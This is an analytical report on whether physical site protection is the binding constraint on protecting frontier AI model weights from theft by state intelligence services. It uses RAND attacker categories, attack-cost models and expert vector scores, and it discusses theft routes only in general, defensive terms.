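# Whether physical protection is the binding constraint on securing AI model weights against states

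## Model weights, the routes to stealing them, and the two views

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A developer starts with a network of largely random numbers, runs large amounts of text and other data through it, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch until the outputs become useful. Anyone who has the resulting files, suitable chips and a program that reproduces the network's layout can run the model, and the developer can't control how they use it. Some companies publish their weights. Others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable of their day) secret, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to want them.

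Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, from a finished model. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to find chips and work out the architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers, though the structure of the files may reveal it. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that direct access to the weights saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, not counting talent and infrastructure. Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, noted that theft also harms the developer because whoever holds the weights can strip out the safety training added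 before release.

The files are also large. RAND put GPT-4's weights in the terabytes, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Nobody can memorise that much data or pass it on in conversation, whereas the ideas behind a model sometimes fit into a few lines of code. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) study by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason. Size hinders some thieves much more than others. Two terabytes take about six months to leak over a covert channel at one megabit a second, but four and a half hours to send over an ordinary gigabit connection, and they fit on a portable drive that someone could carry out in a pocket.

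A developer has to keep copies of the weights wherever the model is trained, studied or run, so securing one campus protects only the copies held there. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), the RAND study that supplied the cost figures above, distinguishes five settings: the training cluster, the research environment where staff modify and probe finished models, internal use by the company, the servers that handle public requests, and the premises of outside organisations that run the model themselves. Storage systems hold further copies. Thiergart observed in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, a practice she expected companies to scale back.

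### Who the thieves are

RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for a system able to withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research ideas, reproduces the attacker scale unchanged.

| Category | Typical operation | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
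|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic effort by a professional | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate; also a lone insider, who has fewer resources but real access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
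| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

A system at SL1, SL3 or SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of it. For SL5, Nevo and colleagues require only a plausible claim that the system can likely thwart most operations. In 2024 they judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A year later, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

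"State-level" covers both OC4 and OC5. The leading cyber powers can each mount an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year. OC5 describes the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most, which have a hundred times the money and use access that took decades to build. Both categories include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hackers, so either kind of team could send someone to the site. It is unclear whether a state would need to. An OC4 team has one year and $10 million, so it has to choose between approaches and will probably drop any that looks slow or likely to end in an arrest. An OC5 operation can pursue several approaches at once and wait years for a recruit to win promotion. Physical protection might therefore make some difference against OC5 even if it makes none against OC4.

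### The routes

Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors and score how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. A vector is a single technique, such as guessing a password or planting a device. In this report, a route is a complete way of reaching the weights and taking them away, usually using several vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a real campaign to combine techniques from different categories, in sequence or in parallel.

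The routes fall into four groups. They match the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which defines SL5 as cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security. On a network route, the attacker works remotely and may exploit a zero-day (a software flaw that the vendor has not yet found or fixed), steal an employee's credentials, or find a copy left unprotected. An air gap, which leaves the protected system with no network connection to the outside, prevents the easier network attacks, although RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as a separate vector. Supply-chain compromise means tampering with hardware, software or services before or while the target organisation uses them. Insider routes rely on a person with authorised access, whom a foreign service may bribe, threaten, or place in the job. On a physical route, the attacker may break in,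 slip past entry controls, attach a device to the hardware, or steal a disk. Physical routes also include eavesdropping from nearby, since working electronics emit electromagnetic signals that can reveal what they process. Measures against this eavesdropping are called TEMPEST.

Intelligence agencies use the term "close-access operation" for putting a person or a device at or near the target system, or handling its equipment before delivery. The term covers methods from more than one of these groups. For example, an agency that intercepts a server in transit and adds a transmitter has carried out both a close-access operation and a supply-chain compromise.

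These overlaps matter because the same theft can be used to support opposing conclusions. For example, a foreign intelligence service might pay a technician who replaces failed drives in a data center to plug a small device into a machine, or to pocket a drive he should have destroyed. The technician is an insider, but the theft is also physical because he has to handle the hardware, and if he works for an outside maintenance firm, it is arguably a supplier problem as well. Someone who classifies the case under "insiders" will count it as evidence that physical barriers are irrelevant, while someone who classifies it under "physical access" will count it as evidence that access to the machine decides everything. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Nevo explicitly combines the two categories: he wants hardware that resists physical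 access, including by insiders authorized to be in the room.

### What counts as physical protection

Physical protection covers the barriers, guards, entry control, searches, alarms and shielding that keep people and devices away from hardware. Dividing these measures into two kinds clears up part of the confusion. Site hardening is the part built into a place: fences, walls, vestibules, shielding and a guard force. The other kind governs people the site has already let in.

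*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard from a cross-industry task force, sets rules for both the building and the people inside it. The construction rules draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for rooms that hold the most sensitive classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. The room must have radio shielding to stop signals from escaping, and every entrance must have a vestibule with interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an authorised person through. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance, including vendors, needs a continuous escort who logs what they do.

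A developer can have either kind of physical protection without the other. It could put escorts, searches and a two-person rule into an ordinary commercial building, or it could build a bunker and let maintenance staff come and go with their bags unopened. The bribed technician would have a much harder time in the commercial building than in the bunker. Evidence that insiders with physical access are dangerous therefore supports searches and escorts, but only weakly supports hardened construction.

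Protections inside the chips belong to neither kind. Tamper-resistant hardware and confidential computing both limit what an attacker gains after reaching the machine. Confidential computing is a set of processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and let outsiders verify which code is running. If these protections worked perfectly against someone holding the hardware, keeping people away from it would matter less.

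### What "binding constraint" means

A protection is the binding constraint when improving it would lower the risk of theft now, because the attacker's easiest route runs through it. Suppose that a developer serves its model from machines that face the internet, and that a foreign service already has a software flaw that lets it in. More guards would not affect that theft. If the developer then repairs its software and moves the weights onto an air-gapped network, the service has to find a willing employee, a careless supplier or a way into the building. More guards may then lower the risk, because the route through software has become harder.

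In practice, attackers do not know for certain which route is easiest, and a rich one can try several at once, so strengthening the second-weakest point may lower the risk somewhat even before it becomes the binding constraint. However, a sound measure can stop a real kind of attack and still do almost nothing to prevent the most likely theft.

This report covers only theft. Physical protection may well be more useful against sabotage, because a saboteur does not have to remove anything from the site.

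### The two views

On the sceptical view, heavy spending on walls, guards and shielding does little to lower the risk of theft, because a state has better options that even perfect physical barriers would not stop. Its hackers can work from a government office at home, where they face little danger of arrest and can keep trying. It can tamper with a component that is then delivered with its paperwork in order. It can also recruit an engineer who is authorised to enter the building.

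Published work supports much of this. Nevo writes that software vulnerabilities drive a major portion of data intrusions and that people are among the most common ways in. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues set out eight urgent priorities for frontier developers: a proper security plan, fewer and better-monitored copies of the weights, fewer people with access, hardened software interfaces, insider-threat programmes, several layers of defence, outside teams to attack the system, and confidential computing. Site hardening is not on the list, but its absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose measures that developers had not fully carried out and could mostly achieve within about a year, which rules out most construction whatever its merits.

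The strong sceptical view is thus a reconstruction from claims that various authors hold. Nevo, who does not go so far, argues that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. He wants the US government to build data centers that could do both, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Thiergart and colleagues state the opposing, foundational view directly: "Physical security forms the foundation for all other SL5 protections." Every other control, on this view, depends on the attacker being somewhere else. Their own design keeps the weights in weight enclaves, small isolated zones that hold the only systems able to read them directly, inside a network with no outside connection. An output-rate limit, which is a hardware cap on outgoing data, makes leaking the files impractically slow even if every other defence fails.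 These measures are strong against a remote attacker, but someone standing in the enclave can attach a transmitter to the air-gapped machine or bypass the rate limit by carrying out a drive. Encryption does not fully solve this problem, because chips have to work on sensitive data in unencrypted form, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Defenders of this view can add that intelligence agencies have long sent people and devices close to targets they could not reach remotely.

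By "foundation," Thiergart and colleagues mean that other protections depend on physical security. They do not claim that physical intrusion is currently the easiest way to steal anyone's weights, and most of their draft deals with networks, staff, suppliers and chips. The stronger view, that site hardening is the binding constraint at present, goes beyond what they wrote and is also a reconstruction.

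Once both views are limited to what people have actually defended, much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and for a developer in that position the sceptical view seems hard to dispute. Thiergart and colleagues are planning for a developer that has already disconnected its model from the internet. They want SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, and they list facility construction among the things that nobody can add at short notice. A developer could accept that physical protection would help it little this year and still need to start construction now, if it expects its network defences to become good enough that a foreign intelligence service would rather send someone to the site.

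## What attack-cost models say about when hardening pays

Both views are claims about costs. The sceptical view is about which route is cheapest, and the foundational view is about how little work remains once a thief has reached the hardware. Both can be true, and a simple model from security economics helps show what follows if they are.

### The weakest-link model

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the ways people's separate efforts combine into a shared defence. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same categories to computer systems and illustrates them with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on all the builders' work, the sum of their efforts matters. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, only the smallest effort matters, which is the weakest-link case. If the city has several walls and only the highest counts,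 the largest effort matters. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* describes the weakest-link case as a siege in which each family guards its own stretch of wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest and most cowardly family.

Varian studied how hard each of many defenders chooses to work and how much they leave to one another. An AI developer is a single defender dividing one budget between several routes of attack, so most of his results about free riding don't apply, but his case in which security depends on the minimum effort does. Böhme and Moore (2010) give a version that fits better, in which one defender faces a number of possible attacks, each with its own cost to the attacker, and the attacker picks the cheapest one that is still profitable. Protection then equals the cost of the cheapest route, and raising the cost of any other route achieves nothing.

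RAND reaches the same conclusion without the economics. It warns that extra investment against one category of attack "does not compensate for gaps" in another, because different kinds of attack often provide separate paths to the weights. If a developer secures its main systems thoroughly but leaves a less secure copy elsewhere, a thief will take that copy instead. Both sceptics and advocates of physical hardening can cite this warning, because neither physical protection nor software security can make up for the lack of the other.

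Attackers do switch routes, at least in card fraud. Böhme and Moore report that when British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as the banks had expected. But fraudsters kept cloning British cards and withdrew the cash from foreign machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud on purchases without the physical card rose much further than the banks had forecast. Fraudsters try thousands of cards and learn quickly which tricks work, so they probably adapt faster than an intelligence service planning one theft, though the service has more time to study its target beforehand.

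### Adding physical access to the model

The foundational view needs a term of its own, because a physical theft has two stages. Let *e* be the cost of getting a person or device to the hardware, and *r* the cost of the work that remains once it is there. The whole physical route costs *e* + *r*. Let *n* be the cost of the network route, *i* the cost of using an insider who already has access to the relevant systems, and *s* the cost of going through the supply chain. Protection is then

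min(*n*, *i*, *s*, *e* + *r*).

If physical access undermines every other control, then *r* is small, and nearly all the protection on the physical route has to come from *e*. The stronger claim about site hardening also requires *e* + *r* to be the smallest of the four terms, which a small *r* does not guarantee. The size of *r* depends on the hardware, and laboratory attacks provide some evidence about it.

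A thief can break in, at cost *b*, or recruit a technician authorized to handle the machines, at cost *t*, so *e* is itself the smaller of these two costs. Fences, walls and guards mostly raise *b*, while searches, escorts and the rule that two people must be present mostly raise *t*.

The table shows an example in which *r* stays at 10. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

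| Situation | *n* | *i* | *s* | *b* | *t* | *e* + *r* | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 40 | 20 (network) |
| Strengthen network, insider and supplier defences | 200 | 150 | 150 | 80 | 30 | 40 | 40 (technician) |
| Then harden the building | 200 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 30 | 40 | 40 (technician) |
| Search and escort technicians instead | 200 | 150 | 150 | 80 | 120 | 90 | 90 (break-in) |
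| Harden the building as well | 200 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 120 | 130 | 130 (technician) |

The sceptic is right at first, because the network route costs 20 and fortifying the data center would leave protection at 20. Fixing the network, insider and supplier routes doubles protection to 40, and the physical route becomes the cheapest. Hardening the building still does nothing, because the cheapest physical attack uses a technician rather than a break-in. Once searches and escorts have made using the technician expensive, a break-in becomes the cheapest option, and hardening the building raises protection from 90 to 130.

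So physical protection can be the binding constraint while site hardening is not. This holds only if recruiting a technician costs less than breaking in. If a site escorted technicians well but left a back door unlocked, breaking in would cost less.

The insider route and the technician route are also tied at the starting point, each costing 40 once *r* is included in the latter. If the developer fixed only the network, protection would rise to 40. Raising it further would then require both a better insider programme and better searches, since neither would help alone. Someone who tested each measure separately could conclude that neither was worth buying.

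Raising *r* also protects the physical route. In the second row of the table, tamper-resistant hardware that lifted *r* from 10 to 100 would bring protection to 130 without any change to the building or to how technicians are treated. In this simple version of the model, a unit of *r* adds exactly as much protection as a unit of *e*. The model also simplifies by using a single value of *r* for every attacker. A burglar may have ten minutes with the machine before guards arrive, while a technician may have several hours, the right tools and a legitimate reason to open the cabinet. The technician's *r* is therefore probably lower, which makes recruiting him even more attractive to an attacker.

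These improvements prevent a theft only if they raise its cost above what the thief is willing to spend. Suppose each unit stands for $100,000. RAND gives an OC4 operation, the standard effort of a leading cyber power, a budget of $10 million, or 100 units. Protection of 20, 40 or 90 would not stop that operation, but 130 would. Stronger network, insider and supplier defences would therefore not prevent the theft by themselves, and adding searches and escorts would still leave protection at 90. The theft would cost more than the budget only if the developer also hardened the building. An OC5 operation has $1 billion, or 10,000 units, and could afford any route in the table.

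### Uncertain costs and repeated attempts

In the model so far, the developer knows what each route costs, but no real developer does. The route that appears second-cheapest therefore also matters to some extent, because it may turn out to be the cheapest.

Suppose a network route is equally likely to cost a thief 10 or 50, and a technician route 20 or 60. The averages are 30 and 40, and a developer using only these would conclude that searching technicians was pointless. But if the two costs vary independently and the thief, who has studied the target, knows both, the cheaper route costs 10 in two of the four cases, 20 in one and 50 in the other, for an average of 22.5. Closing the technician route completely raises that average to 30, while closing only the network route raises it to 40. Securing the network is still much the better investment, but searching technicians also has some value.

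That value disappears when the cost ranges for the two routes do not overlap. If the network route costs between 10 and 30 and the cheapest physical route costs at least 60, uncertainty about the exact figures is not a reason to add guards. A sceptic who thinks today's developers are in this position can therefore accept everything above about uncertainty and still doubt that guards are worth adding.

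A thief with enough money does not have to choose one route. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ).

If an intelligence service has a 30% chance of stealing the weights over the network, 10% through an insider, and 5% each through a supplier and through physical access, its overall chance is about 43%, assuming the routes are independent. Perfect physical protection would cut this to 40%, whereas perfect network protection would cut it to 19%. If the developer has already closed the network route, perfect physical protection cuts the remaining risk from 19% to 14.5%. That is a reduction of about 4 percentage points, compared with 3 when the network route was open, and it removes almost a quarter of the risk instead of about a fourteenth.

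Weaker routes therefore matter more against an OC5 operation than against a team that can make only one serious attempt. Repetition also favours hackers over burglars. Under the same formula, an attempt with a 5% chance of success, repeated twenty times, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A remote team might well try twenty times, but a service that sent burglars to the same campus twenty times would probably have several of them arrested, and the guards would notice the pattern. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations.

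The 64% figure relies on the strong assumption that attempts are independent. Twenty attempts that rely on the same software flaw may all fail for the same reason, which would make the true figure lower. A failed attempt may also lead the developer to tighten security everywhere. When RAND says that different kinds of attack can be "independent paths", it means that a thief can use one without the other, not that their chances of success are statistically independent.

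### Attackers who combine routes

Thieves can also combine routes, and then the minimum of the four terms overstates the protection. *Requirements and Recommendations for a Physical Attack Characterization Framework* (McGrath, Scott and Slone, 2023), a study for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an attack as physical or cyber by its last step, the one that directly causes the harm. In a physical-enabled cyber attack, someone might break in to plug a removable drive into a computer, and malicious software then causes the harm. In a cyber-enabled physical attack, a hacker might steal the codes that open the building.

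Breaking each route into steps gives a better model. Suppose the network route costs 200, of which 150 is for getting into the isolated network from outside and 50 is for finding the weights and sending them out. Suppose also that the developer has bought very good tamper-resistant hardware, so that *r* is 130, but has done nothing about its technicians, who still cost 30 to recruit. The basic formula puts the physical route at 160 and protection at 150, the cost of the insider and supplier routes, which are now the cheapest. But a technician could connect a small radio device to the isolated network without touching the servers. The thief would then pay 30 for the technician and 50 for the network work, a total of 80.

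The expensive hardware made no difference to this theft, because the technician never attacked it. Raising *t* to 120 would have raised the cost of the combined route to 170. Keeping people away from equipment can therefore raise the cost of several routes at once, while raising *r* affects only the route that ends in an attack on the machine itself. This is the model's best argument for calling physical security a foundation. Even so, when the cheapest way in is a technician, the model supports adding searches and escorts before walls.

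A cyber attack can also make a physical one easier. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, 2013) describes blended attacks, in which an adversary uses one domain to weaken defences in the other. A hacker who can issue a valid badge or switch off a camera lowers *b* without going near the building. If the badge system runs on an ordinary office network, money spent on the doors may buy less protection than its price suggests, and some of the money needed to make the doors effective will have to go on securing computers.

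### Arrest, exposure and capabilities already paid for

A fuller estimate of what it costs a service to recruit a technician includes the bribe, the other costs of recruiting him, and the probability that the police catch him multiplied by the damage exposure would do. In the example, *t* = 30 could consist of 20 units for recruiting and running the technician, plus a 5% chance of exposure that would do 200 units of damage. If searches and escorts raise the chance of exposure to 50%, the total becomes 120, the figure in the lower rows of the table. This calculation leaves out part of the benefit of searches, because a search that finds the stolen drive also stops the theft.

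McGrath and colleagues describe an older RAND method that treats escape from retribution as one of five components of an attack. A thief can succeed without escaping retribution, but many attackers care about it so much that denying it can prevent the attempt. This favours the sceptic, since a hacker who stays in his own country risks little, so exposure adds less to *n* than to *e*. However, guards, searches and cameras create much of the chance of arrest at a data center, so a developer can't cite the danger of physical operations as a reason to cut those measures.

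States also differ in how much they mind getting caught. If the service would lose only 20 units from exposure, perhaps because the technician never learned whom he was working for, the same searches raise *t* from 21 to 30. A service that wants the weights badly enough may accept a diplomatic scandal, and deterrence will then matter much less than finding the device or the drive.

Varian models this kind of contest, but with a single level of effort on each side rather than separate routes. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to the value it places on winning. If that ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter an attack. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can and still faces attack. When effort costs both sides the same, a developer can therefore deter a state only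 if the developer values keeping the weights more than the state values having them. A private company may not, particularly if much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

States improve their own ratio by reusing tools they already have. Security analysts often price an attack at what it would cost to develop from scratch, such as $500,000 for a web browser flaw. RAND objects that leading states routinely maintain such capabilities and use them several times, so the marginal cost of one more operation is far below the full cost. If 170 of the network route's 200 units are for tools a state already owns, the route costs that state only 30. Protection in the last row of the table then falls from 130 to 30, and hardening the building again makes no difference.

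Tools for physical operations are reusable too. An intelligence service already has trained recruiters and miniature transmitters, and it may have an agent inside a supplier from an earlier operation. But a flaw in widely used software works against thousands of organisations, while a technician at one campus is useful mainly at that campus. Existing capabilities therefore probably lower the cost of remote attacks more than that of physical ones, at least until the developer removes the network connection that remote tools need. Reusing remote tools still carries a risk because, as RAND points out, each use of a hidden flaw could reveal it and spoil other operations that depend on it.

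### Interruption and neutralisation

Engineers who protect nuclear material have their own model for physical attacks. They rate a site's defences with the formula

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation).

Interruption means that guards reach the intruders before they finish. Neutralisation means that the guards then gain control. A site needs both, since guards can fail by arriving too late or by losing the fight.

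*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) estimates the chance that guards will interrupt intruders before they finish, using a method designed to run on a programmable pocket calculator. The analyst follows one sequence of intruder actions and combines the chance of detection with the time guards need to assess the alarm, communicate and respond. An alarm counts only if the intruders still need more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. Engineers call the last alarm that meets this test the critical detection point.

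At a hypothetical site, guards take five minutes to respond. A sensor on the fence has a 50% chance of detecting intruders when they still need eight minutes. A sensor on the building door has an 80% chance, with six minutes left. A third sensor, on the server cabinet, is excellent, but the intruders need only two more minutes when it sounds, so the guards can't arrive in time. The chance that at least one of the first two sensors detects the intruders is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 90%. If the guards win 80% of the confrontations, the defences stop the intruders 72% of the time.

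Walls help in this calculation by adding delay. If a stronger cabinet took four more minutes to open, an alarm from its sensor would also give the guards time to arrive. But delay is useful only after an alarm, and a recruited technician does not set one off. He shows a valid badge at the gate and the door, so the sensors register him as an expected employee coming to work. Because the probability of detecting him is close to zero, the defences are close to 0% effective against him, however many guards there are, and doubling the thickness of the walls would not delay him.

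The formula therefore suits armed raids better than covert entry. A raid has a definite beginning, and the guards know what they are responding to. Guards can also prevent the loss of uranium by catching the thief at the fence, but catching a technician does not recover weights that a hidden device has already transmitted.

The arithmetic can still be useful for covert theft if the analyst changes the timescale. If an output-rate limit holds a planted device to one megabit a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about six months rather than minutes, and almost any discovery during that period would prevent the theft of the complete file. If staff search the room once a month and each search has a 20% chance of finding the device, six searches find it with a probability of 74%. This assumes the searches are independent, but a device hidden inside a legitimate component might escape all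 of them. Even so, the useful physical measure in this calculation is inspection, not stronger walls or more guards, and it works because the rate limit gives inspectors time.

A digital attack can also make physical defences less effective. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) examined how analysts could use the probabilities of detection, interruption and neutralisation when computers control the physical security system. In the earlier example, a hacker who silenced the door sensor would reduce the chance of interruption from 90% to 50%, and the effectiveness of the whole defence from 72% to 40%, even though the guards and walls were unchanged.

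### Paying for a protection before it binds

The weakest-link model seems to imply that a defender should fix the cheapest route of attack, then whichever route is now cheapest, and so on. Böhme and Moore tested a strategy of this kind. Their defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. If the defender knows all the costs, it blocks the 11 cheapest attacks at once and suffers no attacks.

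In Böhme and Moore's model, under moderate uncertainty, a defender that can invest only once blocks 12 weaknesses. A defender that can invest repeatedly does better by blocking nine and waiting to see which of the others the attacker uses. It suffers attacks in about 6% of rounds instead of 2%, but its return on security spending rises from 31% to 53% because it avoids paying for unneeded protection. Böhme and Moore conclude that leaving known weaknesses open at first can be rational.

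This is a good argument for waiting, and a developer could apply it to site hardening. But the defender in Böhme and Moore's model loses only 2.5% of the asset's value in each successful attack, notices the attack, and can fix the weakness before the next round. Someone who steals a complete copy of the weights has them permanently, and the developer may never find out. RAND notes that most campaigns by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Böhme and Moore also leave out the costs that insecurity imposes on others, which they acknowledge could justify a public policy response even where waiting suits the defender.

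Construction time is another reason to start before the building becomes the weakest point. If a secure building takes three years to finish, a developer that starts only then will leave that weakness open for three years. RAND generally advises organisations to complete one security level before investing in the next, but says that those that need several levels within a few years may have to identify the slow measures from higher levels and begin them in parallel.

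Whether to start the building early depends on how likely the other defences are to succeed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the building costs $50 million. If the network, insider and supplier defences never become good enough, the developer has wasted that money. If they do, it would have needed the building anyway, and starting early prevents a period of exposure. Assume that during this period the lack of a building would add 10 percentage points to the risk of a theft costing $2 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. If the other defences have a 40% chance of succeeding, starting now prevents an average loss of $80 million, while waiting saves an average of $30 million. Ignoring interest, the two are equal when the chance of success is 20%, and waiting is better below that.

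Böhme and Moore find a related effect in their model. When defences require large investments at the outset, a moderately uncertain defender that can invest repeatedly should buy more of them in advance. For a developer, this can reverse the order suggested by the table, which put searching technicians before hardening the building because the technician was the cheaper way in. A developer can introduce bag searches and escorts much faster than it can rebuild a server hall, so it may need to start construction first, even though the walls will do little until the searches are in place.

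## What experts and security standards judge to matter most

The attack-cost tables used invented numbers. The 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues comes closer to real numbers, with expert estimates of how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors. These estimates are chances of success rather than costs, and comparing the physical scores with the others is not straightforward.

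### How RAND produced the scores

RAND interviewed 32 people: six government national security staff who specialised in information security, six prominent figures in the security industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two experts on insider threats. No category covers people whose job is guarding buildings or attacking hardware, although some of the government staff may have known a lot about both.

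Nevo and colleagues sorted the vectors into nine categories. They included a vector if they could find a real attack that had used it. They included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought the attack new but likely, or because several experts reported real cases that had left no public evidence. The experts estimated how feasible the vectors were, then saw draft scores and proposed changes, then discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rough centres of opinion rather than averages. The score for a physical vector could reflect the views of only a handful of people, some of whom had already seen a draft score.

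A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The hypothetical target is an average technology company at SL1, with only the security measures available everywhere. Where a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the target had that defence. They also considered whether the cost and danger would deter the attacker, so the scores already partly account for fear of arrest.

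An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if several more steps remain. For example, Nevo and colleagues mention a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Plugging it into the right machine counts as a success, although the attacker still has to find the files and get them out.

### What the scores imply about physical access

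The table gives every physical, supply-chain and human-intelligence score (human intelligence is spying that works through people), with a selection from the other categories.

| Category | Vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical | Placing a malicious portable device | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical | Physical access to devices in other locations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
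| Physical | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical | Penetrating physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical | Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Network | Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Network | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Network | Access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
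| Network | Social engineering | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Network | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Network | Exploiting wrong configurations | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Network | Planted backdoors in access control | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard-to-reach data | Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hard-to-reach data | Side-channel attacks, including TEMPEST | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard-to-reach data | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
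| Supply chain | Services and equipment the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Outside code and infrastructure | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Vendors with access to information | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Organisational leverage | 1 | 3 | 5 |
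| Human intelligence | Access the organisation has approved | 2 | 3 | 5 |

For an ordinary company facing a standard state operation (OC4), the scores support the sceptic. Social engineering, individual zero-days, stray copies and two of the three supply-chain vectors all score 5, and no physical vector does. But placing a portable device and reaching a device in another location both score 4, the same as bribery and extortion. Anyone who cites these scores as evidence that recruitment is a serious threat has to accept that a planted device is one too. The physical scores shouldn't be averaged, because the low scores for armed attacks don't reduce the danger from an intelligence service that can plant a device instead.

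The scale can no longer separate the categories against OC5, because each of the four main groups has at least one 5, and a 5 covers everything from just over 80% to near certainty. The change from OC4 to OC5 is more informative. Six of the 38 vectors gain two points: evading physical access controls, armed break-in, digital access to air-gapped networks, and the last three human-intelligence vectors in the table. None of the six is an ordinary network attack, partly because many network vectors had already reached 5 at OC4 and could not rise further. The pattern still suggests that getting past a site's controls becomes a dependable option only for top-priority operations.

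Nine attack vectors score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the two state categories. Four are physical, and side-channel attacks count as a fifth because shielding can block some of them. Nevo and colleagues, who count eight such vectors, point out that many companies may not be thinking about them, since a company defending against criminals has no need to. A developer worried about states therefore has reason to re-examine the physical security of its buildings, even if it has handled criminals well for years.

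The scores also suggest that once a developer puts its weights behind an air gap, the network would no longer be an OC4 team's easiest route to them. Digital access to an air-gapped network scores only 2, while evading physical access controls scores 3, bribery 4, and tampering with services or equipment 5. The physical route would then look better than the network, though still worse than suppliers or staff. The comparison is rough, because the experts scored bribery and supply-chain attacks against a company with basic security, and a developer with an air gap would probably have improved its other defences too.

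Some of the physical scores probably have little to do with break-ins. OC3 includes both crime syndicates and a lone insider, and each OC3 score reflects whichever is better at the attack. OC3 scores 4 for placing a device but 1 for evading physical access controls, most likely because the experts were thinking of an employee who can already walk in, or of equipment that nobody guards. If so, the 4 supports device sweeps and searches much more than fences.

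The one-step rule makes comparisons between whole routes unreliable. For example, suppose that steps succeed or fail independently. A network theft that takes five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, then succeeds 59% of the time. A physical theft that takes two steps at 80% each succeeds 64% of the time, even though each step is harder. Nobody asked the experts how many steps remain after a thief reaches the hardware. That number is *r* in the attack-cost model and is central to the foundational view.

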